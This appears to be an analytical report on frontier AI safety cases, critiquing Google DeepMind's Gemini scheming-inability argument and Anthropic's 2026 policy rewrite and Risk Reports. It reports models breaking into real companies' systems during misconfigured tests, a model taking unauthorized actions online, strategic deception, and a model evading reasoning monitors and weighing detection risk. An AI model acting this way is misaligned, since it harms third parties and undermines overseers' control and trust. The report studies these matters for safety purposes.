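| Claim in the safety case | What the reviewers thought the evidence supported |
|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned | At most, a claim about severe harm through scheming in one kind of internal use |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Moderate support that it does not reliably show such stealth on these tests; weak support that it lacks the ability in real use |
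| It lacks basic situational awareness | Moderate support that it does not reliably behave in the ways these tests measure; weak support that it lacks the ability in real use |
| Ordinary oversight would stop anyone without exceptional stealth | An intuitive analogy, with no worked examples or data |

So the case supports a much narrower conclusion than the claim in its title. It gives some reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as configured in the tests, was not good at several skills that a scheming model would find useful. That would not justify giving the model broad access to Google's systems.

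Google DeepMind had already raised ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' list. It acknowledged that the tests might be too narrow, that oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people, and that a model might sandbag. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that the company had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable.

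The reviewers set a high standard, citing the one-in-a-billion failure rates demanded of safety-critical systems. No AI safety case based mainly on tests could demonstrate such a rate. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that the shortcomings reflected the state of the field. They also praised Google DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticize and for releasing its tests.

Whether the standard was fair depends on the safety case's purpose, which remains uncertain. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the case, but the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. It was a useful first attempt as research, but it left too many important assumptions unsupported to be the basis for a deployment decision.

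The closest thing to a reply from Google DeepMind is Phuong's clarification. The reviewers took it to mean that the top claim was deliberately broad, because the company assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This explains the wording, but it makes the case depend even more on oversight that it barely describes.

### What the reviewers recommended

Barrett and colleagues want developers to say which decision a safety case supports and exactly what system it covers, including tools, memory and human supervision. Developers should list the hazards they considered, set limits on acceptable risk, and explain how they tried to detect sandbagging. They should also identify the weakest parts of the argument and the changes that would invalidate it. If they have to withhold evidence, they should say that it exists and let trusted reviewers see it.

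Another recommendation is to name the company, instead of individual employees, as the author of the case. That would make clear who is responsible for the decision, and reviewers might find it easier to criticize an organization than a colleague. Reviewers should also form their own view of the hazards before reading the developer's.

Speed is the main practical obstacle. Google DeepMind limited the case to "immediate successors" of the tested models within four months. The review took three months and covered only one round of criticism, with no time for the company to respond and the reviewers to check its answers. A full-time team could work faster, but reviewers would probably have to start during development, as Buhl and colleagues had proposed for writing the case itself.

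The reviewers also estimated how strongly each test result favored one explanation over another. They found that making the estimates helped their thinking, but the estimates themselves were of little direct use because they depended too heavily on personal judgment.

### Would newer models still pass?

By the time Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the four months had passed. Google repeated the tests on an earlier version of the model, which solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, though elsewhere in the same report Google refers to five stealth tests. Google found the scores broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models and concluded that the model was still below the relevant level.

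This time the company also checked for sandbagging. It had not done so in the original case, and the reviewers later criticized that omission. The company found no examples, but in some transcripts the model clearly identified its environment as artificial, and in one stealth test its output raised the possibility that the reviewer was a language model it could manipulate. The checks are therefore evidence against sandbagging but don't rule it out.

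The inability argument also affected how Google interpreted other evidence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. That reply is only as strong as the tests of those abilities. In another outside test, the model could not consistently carry out complicated sabotage of AI research, which gives the reply some independent support.

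Google called this area exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk it would accept, so a bad result would not automatically have stopped the launch.

Gemini 4 Argon makes the argument harder to sustain. thezvi reports that it recognizes tests much more often than earlier models, and that it can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks. In one passage he quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A single remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that Argon had some awareness of its situation.

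If Argon has basic situational awareness, an argument of the 2025 kind would depend entirely on Argon being incapable of stealth, and the reviewers found only two informative tests of that. If the stealth threshold is among those Google could not rule out for Argon, the inability argument has already failed and Google would need a control argument. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on AI control, covering monitoring and prevention, so the company was at least working toward one.

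### The break-ins of May 2026

In September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The Wall Street Journal first reported the incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the security firm Irregular had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one. The model guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In the other two cases, it searched the web, found login details for other companies in public repositories, and used them.

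The test environment was supposed to be closed, but Gemini had internet access by mistake. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributed the incident to human error and noted that the model reportedly took no information. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said the company had made sure the three organizations knew (TelecomTalk, *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*). Google did not regard the behavior as misalignment, because the model stopped by itself in all three cases.

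Google also told reporters that it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This defense is only partly convincing. The model did stop, but only after entering systems it had no permission to use, and the barrier that should have kept it off the internet had failed. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, about seven weeks before Google's confirmation.

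The scheming case dealt with a misaligned model working secretly inside Google. It did not cover this setting, where a model in an outside firm's test apparently treated its actions as what it had been told to do. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google used outside cyber tests as evidence about the model but did not assess the danger that a test might reach real companies.

Barrett and colleagues had described a similar case a few weeks earlier, as one of several scenarios. In it, a researcher runs a test in an internal sandbox with privileged access and an unrestricted internet connection, and the model collects passwords and sets up a base outside the company's control. They thought the model would need hacking and planning skills, and that stealth and situational awareness would help but were not necessary. The real incident was far less serious but had the same basic cause, a badly configured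 test.

The incident also complicates the idea that a model is safer when it understands less about its situation. Gemini entered the three systems because it mistook real companies for part of the exercise, and it reportedly stopped once it recognized the mistake. Better situational awareness might have prevented the break-ins. This doesn't refute the scheming case, which concerns models with bad goals, but a low situational-awareness score is not evidence that a model will avoid accidents like this.

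### The five tests

| Test | Scheming case, May 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Unknown: no public rule made a release depend on it | Pass on paper for misuse; fail for misalignment, which had no acceptance criteria | Partial: Google limited access first, but what would have blocked a release is unclear |
| Timing | Unknown: the role of the case in deployment decisions is unclear | Probably pass: Google describes an assessment made before the launch decision | Unknown: the public safety post came 13 days after the announcement |
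| Argument | Pass for clarity, although important assumptions lack support | Partial: readers get threat models and results, but not always the link between them | Doubtful: thezvi often could not tell what the scores meant |
| Outside check | Partial: a serious review, but almost a year later and without private evidence | Partial: outsiders tested the model, but no named reviewer assessed the whole argument | Partial: the report covers independent testing, but this is not a review of the argument |
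| Consequence | Unknown: no public change to a release or safeguard | Unknown: Google kept protections as a precaution, but did not trace a change to a safety case | Partial: Google restricted access over cyber risks, but did not publicly credit a safety case |

According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google said it had to strengthen four kinds of safeguards before wider release: protection against misuse, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads, monitoring for misalignment, and secure test environments. These changes are tied to a release decision, so the verdict on consequence for Argon could improve. To pass, Google would have to show that a safety argument led to the changes, since the break-ins in May or similar incidents at other companies could have prompted the same list.

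## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and its Risk Reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its rule that a failed safety argument must lead to stronger protections or a halt. It promised instead to publish Risk Reports, which regularly assess the risks from all its public models and some internal ones. Version 3.0 of the policy still describes the arguments a responsible developer should be able to make, but mostly as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations through example, research and policy advocacy, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

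### What a developer should be able to argue

The recommendations ask for a "strong argument" at each of four thresholds. Anthropic lists its own plans separately.

| What the model can do | What any frontier developer should argue | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
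| Help well-resourced teams develop new weapons of this kind | These teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage where people rely on it heavily | AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely | Describe the models' abilities, behavior, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports |
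| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams | No user, state-backed thief or employee, including the chief executive, will gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself | Research on security, central records of AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming and outside review |

This describes safety requirements at least as demanding as version 2.2's. It covers the company's own leaders and warns that a capable model might manipulate the evidence about its safety. The commitments in the last column are weaker. For basic weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee it. For new weapons, it doesn't state that expectation. It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 but promises only to match ASL-3, which is meant for much weaker attackers.

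Anthropic's policy no longer requires an "affirmative case". In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest Anthropic listed in mid-November, the phrase appears only in the changelog, where the entry for October 2024 still reads "we now require an affirmative case".

| Clause | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must argue | A fully assessed model is far enough below each threshold, or its protections are good enough; at AI R&D-4, an affirmative case about misaligned goals | How much risk remains for each threat and overall, and whether the benefits justify it |
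| When | After a set increase in computing power or six months of other improvements | Every three to six months, with separate analyses of some new models |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment | The same two executives, who inform the board and the Trust promptly after approving the report |
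| Outside review of the finished argument | Not compulsory | Compulsory if a model crosses the automated R&D threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the Trust asks for it |
| If the argument fails | Treat the model as over the threshold and add protections; restrict deployment and further scaling if the protections are inadequate | No general rule; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

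The rewrite also changed the standard of acceptable risk. Version 2.2 required protections to reduce risk to acceptable levels. Anthropic now has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, so a large enough expected benefit could justify a substantial risk.

The new policy is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The old policy's footnote about competitors required Anthropic only to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation.

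### When Anthropic still has to delay

Anthropic must still make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay development and deployment until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's protections are worse.

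Neither duty applies if a reckless competitor is level with Anthropic. Uncertainty also favors the company, because neither duty begins until Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. In 2024, uncertainty about a model was instead a reason for more protection. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 clarified that it remains free to do so, but this only permits a pause, so a critic could not hold the company to one.

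"Highly capable" means that Anthropic has concluded a model crosses the automated R&D threshold. The same conclusion is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review. Most of what still binds the company therefore depends on this definition, which Anthropic rewrote twice in five months:

- **Version 3.0, February:** a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.
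- **Version 3.1, April:** models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI research by AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress compared with what Anthropic would otherwise expect.
- **Version 3.4, July:** the same, except that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research.

Suppose AI progress once ran at 10 units a year, would have slowed to 6 without help from AI, and now runs at 12 because of that help. Under version 3.1, this counts as a doubling because 12 is twice 6. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20, twice the earlier rate.

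Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate of progress suggests the trend will continue, not accelerate. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But a company whose models do most of its research could stay below the threshold for a long time if the models could not replace the whole research staff and other factors slowed progress.

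The May revision to the threshold for new weapons is harder to classify. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты…*, a Russian news report discussed below, calls it a loosening, because a model must now substitute for scarce experts, whereas before it only had to help significantly. But Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it.

### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

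Anthropic's announcement gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that it is high either. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. The second reason is that the US government had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. The third is that one company may be unable to provide some of the protections required at the higher levels alone. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

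Ambiguous evidence alone is a poor reason to drop the old default, which was meant for that situation and, by Anthropic's own account, had led to better safeguards. But if the company also cannot put the next set of protections in place, the old default would stop it indefinitely.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much a pause by one leading company would slow the others, and on how much the company's safety work needs the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation, but chose to change the rule in advance. It said that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily would have undermined the policy's spirit.

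If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is very burdensome, a company has a reason not to declare it. Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this could happen. Anthropic judged, on partly subjective grounds, that the model had not crossed the threshold, so it did not have to make an affirmative case. No public evidence shows that the burden influenced the judgment. The rewrite reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because crossing the automated R&D threshold can still lead to outside review and a duty to delay.

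### Did Anthropic break a promise?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that it did. He credits the company with admitting the change before it had to act on the old rule, but says people had relied on the earlier commitments and that future coordination between companies and governments will be harder. He also reports the view of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the rewrite. Karnofsky considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

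The old policy allowed for revision, and its footnote included an exception in case of reckless competitors. But a reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected Anthropic to use that exception only after such a competitor appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the general rule because it thought one was likely to appear. People who had defended scaling policies as a way to make a pause happen when needed have the strongest complaint, because Anthropic withdrew the part of the policy meant to do that.

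In a second post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He reasons that if the recommendations describe what keeps catastrophic risk low, then it is presumably not enough for Anthropic to do less than they recommend. He thinks the policy relies mainly on readers trusting the company, because it leaves so much to judgment.

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Other goals were easier, such as launching a set of security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

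Dario Amodei gives an example of a larger sacrifice in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei writes that Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the delay used up much of a lead of several months. If so, the sacrifice was real, but the scaling policy did not require it. Cyberattacks are not among the policy's four thresholds, and the lead would have obliged Anthropic to delay only if it had also concluded that the model was highly capable.

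Calvin objects, among other things, to the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Commercial pressure on how Anthropic uses that flexibility has since grown. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking that has more than 1,000 signatures.

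### The argument in the Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy in February and its second on 14 August. In between, it wrote an update for the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. In the update, it put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models" and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic thought the errors did not matter much for this model, but that the same standard of work would not be good enough for stronger ones. In one copy of the update, it also wrote that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In another copy, it claimed such a path only for the alignment failures it had already identified in Mythos Preview.

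The August report is 186 pages long and covers models and practices up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares the report's conclusions with February's and finds that two of the four risk estimates went up, though neither rose above "low". The two were for misalignment, which had been "very low", and for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The estimate for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests.

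The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of a safety case, although the company does not have to call it one. It rests on eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
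4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is hidden and affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to occur.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds a misaligned model is low.

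This combines an inability argument (claim 1), trustworthiness arguments (claims 2 to 4) and control arguments (claims 5 and 6). For the most dangerous kind of model, one with hidden bad goals everywhere, most of the reassurance comes from claim 3. For illustration, if "very unlikely" meant a 2% chance and the safeguards worked 60% of the time, the chance of a misaligned model that the safeguards could not stop would be 0.8%. If the 2% were really 10%, that chance would be 4%.

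Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It judges that each alone shows only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they do not share a weakness. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could be a shared weakness, because it would weaken the alignment tests and perhaps the reassuring experience with earlier models.

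The report also discloses failures in the process behind this evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi comments on the report's section headings about training on misaligned behavior during a production run, agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources, and grading that put pressure on models' written reasoning. METR's questions had already exposed the grading problem in 2025.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, access to internal documents and asked it to judge the report's honesty. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) reports that the model found the report mostly candid but one section too reassuring, and objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The favorable verdict is worth little because a misaligned model could give the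 same one, but the specific criticisms are more useful because people inside the company can check them.

### Eleven months without a safeguard

The most serious disclosure was that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations there, the same news report says. A setting meant only for employees had switched off both the blocking and the logging. In April, Anthropic also learned that several contractors had obtained a key that gave access to its models, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological classifiers for about two weeks.

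Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams, and the company read 62 closely. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but concluded that other problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

Anthropic had introduced these classifiers in May 2025, and its case for them treated other routes, such as a trusted customer's access, as unlikely to succeed. But a large group of people had such a route almost from the start. The February 2026 report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Like the Nimrod safety case, Anthropic's written argument did not match the system in use, although Anthropic found its mistake before any known harm.

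The new policy requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy departures from the protections in the previous one, and the August report did so. The policy deserves some credit for that disclosure, because under version 2.2 no regular public report had to include such failures.

### The break-ins during testing

On 30 July, two weeks before the August report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models were working in test environments built by an outside partner and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on released models.

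According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. If affected runs were spread evenly, a developer who examined 1,000 of these test runs would have a 4% chance of seeing at least one.

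The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, covering about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this is good evidence about break-ins of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about incidents that look different or anything Claude might overlook.

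The January break-in happened before Anthropic published the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and the first Risk Report, and nobody at the company knew about it when the reports were written. The February report's appendix on monitoring has headings for employees' everyday use, code changes, security and outside users, but none for tests run by outside partners. A report can discuss a risk without giving it a heading, but Anthropic's monitoring did not catch the break-in for seven months.

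The break-ins weaken the reasons for concluding that the risk was low, because Claims 5 and 6 in the August report rely on isolation and monitoring, and a model got out of its test environment without the company noticing. They don't refute the conclusion itself, since none of them approached the catastrophes that the Risk Reports are about. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The August report also has sections on isolating models during training and evaluations.

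Anthropic's first explanation was too narrow. Calvin criticizes a letter to Congress in which the company said the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Misconfiguration does not explain a separate incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

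By the end of August, Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger isolation and stricter controls on training among the changes. A competitor's disclosure and a search of old transcripts prompted these substantial measures. Anthropic recorded the problem in its Risk Reports after finding it by other means.

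### What METR concluded

No rule required an outside review of the August report, but METR reviewed two of its sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the report's internal version and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

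The review of automated research was based on much better access, including to a private version of the report and a lot of other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

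Under version 2.2, a plausible crossing would have been enough to trigger stronger protections. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own conclusion decides whether a model is highly capable, even if an outside reviewer doubts it. METR's doubt became public almost four months after the date it concerns. Anthropic had also taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside four large developers. That study usefully complements these reviews because it does not depend on a company writing the first draft of the argument.

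### The five tests

| Test | February 2026 report | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Fail in general: version 3.0 set no consequence for an inconclusive argument outside two situations involving competitors | Fail in general, for the same reason; Anthropic kept its existing protections and paused some work, but by choice |
| Timing | Unknown for individual releases: the policy does not tie Risk Reports to them | Fail as a release case: the report covers models already in use, although it describes a review before internal deployment |
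| Argument | Partial: it assesses several threats but overlooked the contractor platforms | Pass: readers can find the claims, limitations and many of the company's own mistakes |
| Outside check | Partial: METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in May | Pass for automated research; partial for misalignment, where METR had limited access; METR's two reviews do not cover weapons |
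| Consequence | Unknown: no public change to a release or safeguard traces back to it | Partial: Anthropic raised two risk estimates and tightened its testing, but the incidents prompted the changes to testing, not the report |

Anthropic also said in August that it had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be stronger than Mythos. That could be evidence that Anthropic's risk assessments affect its decisions, if the company showed that the assessment led to this one. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing its development more broadly.
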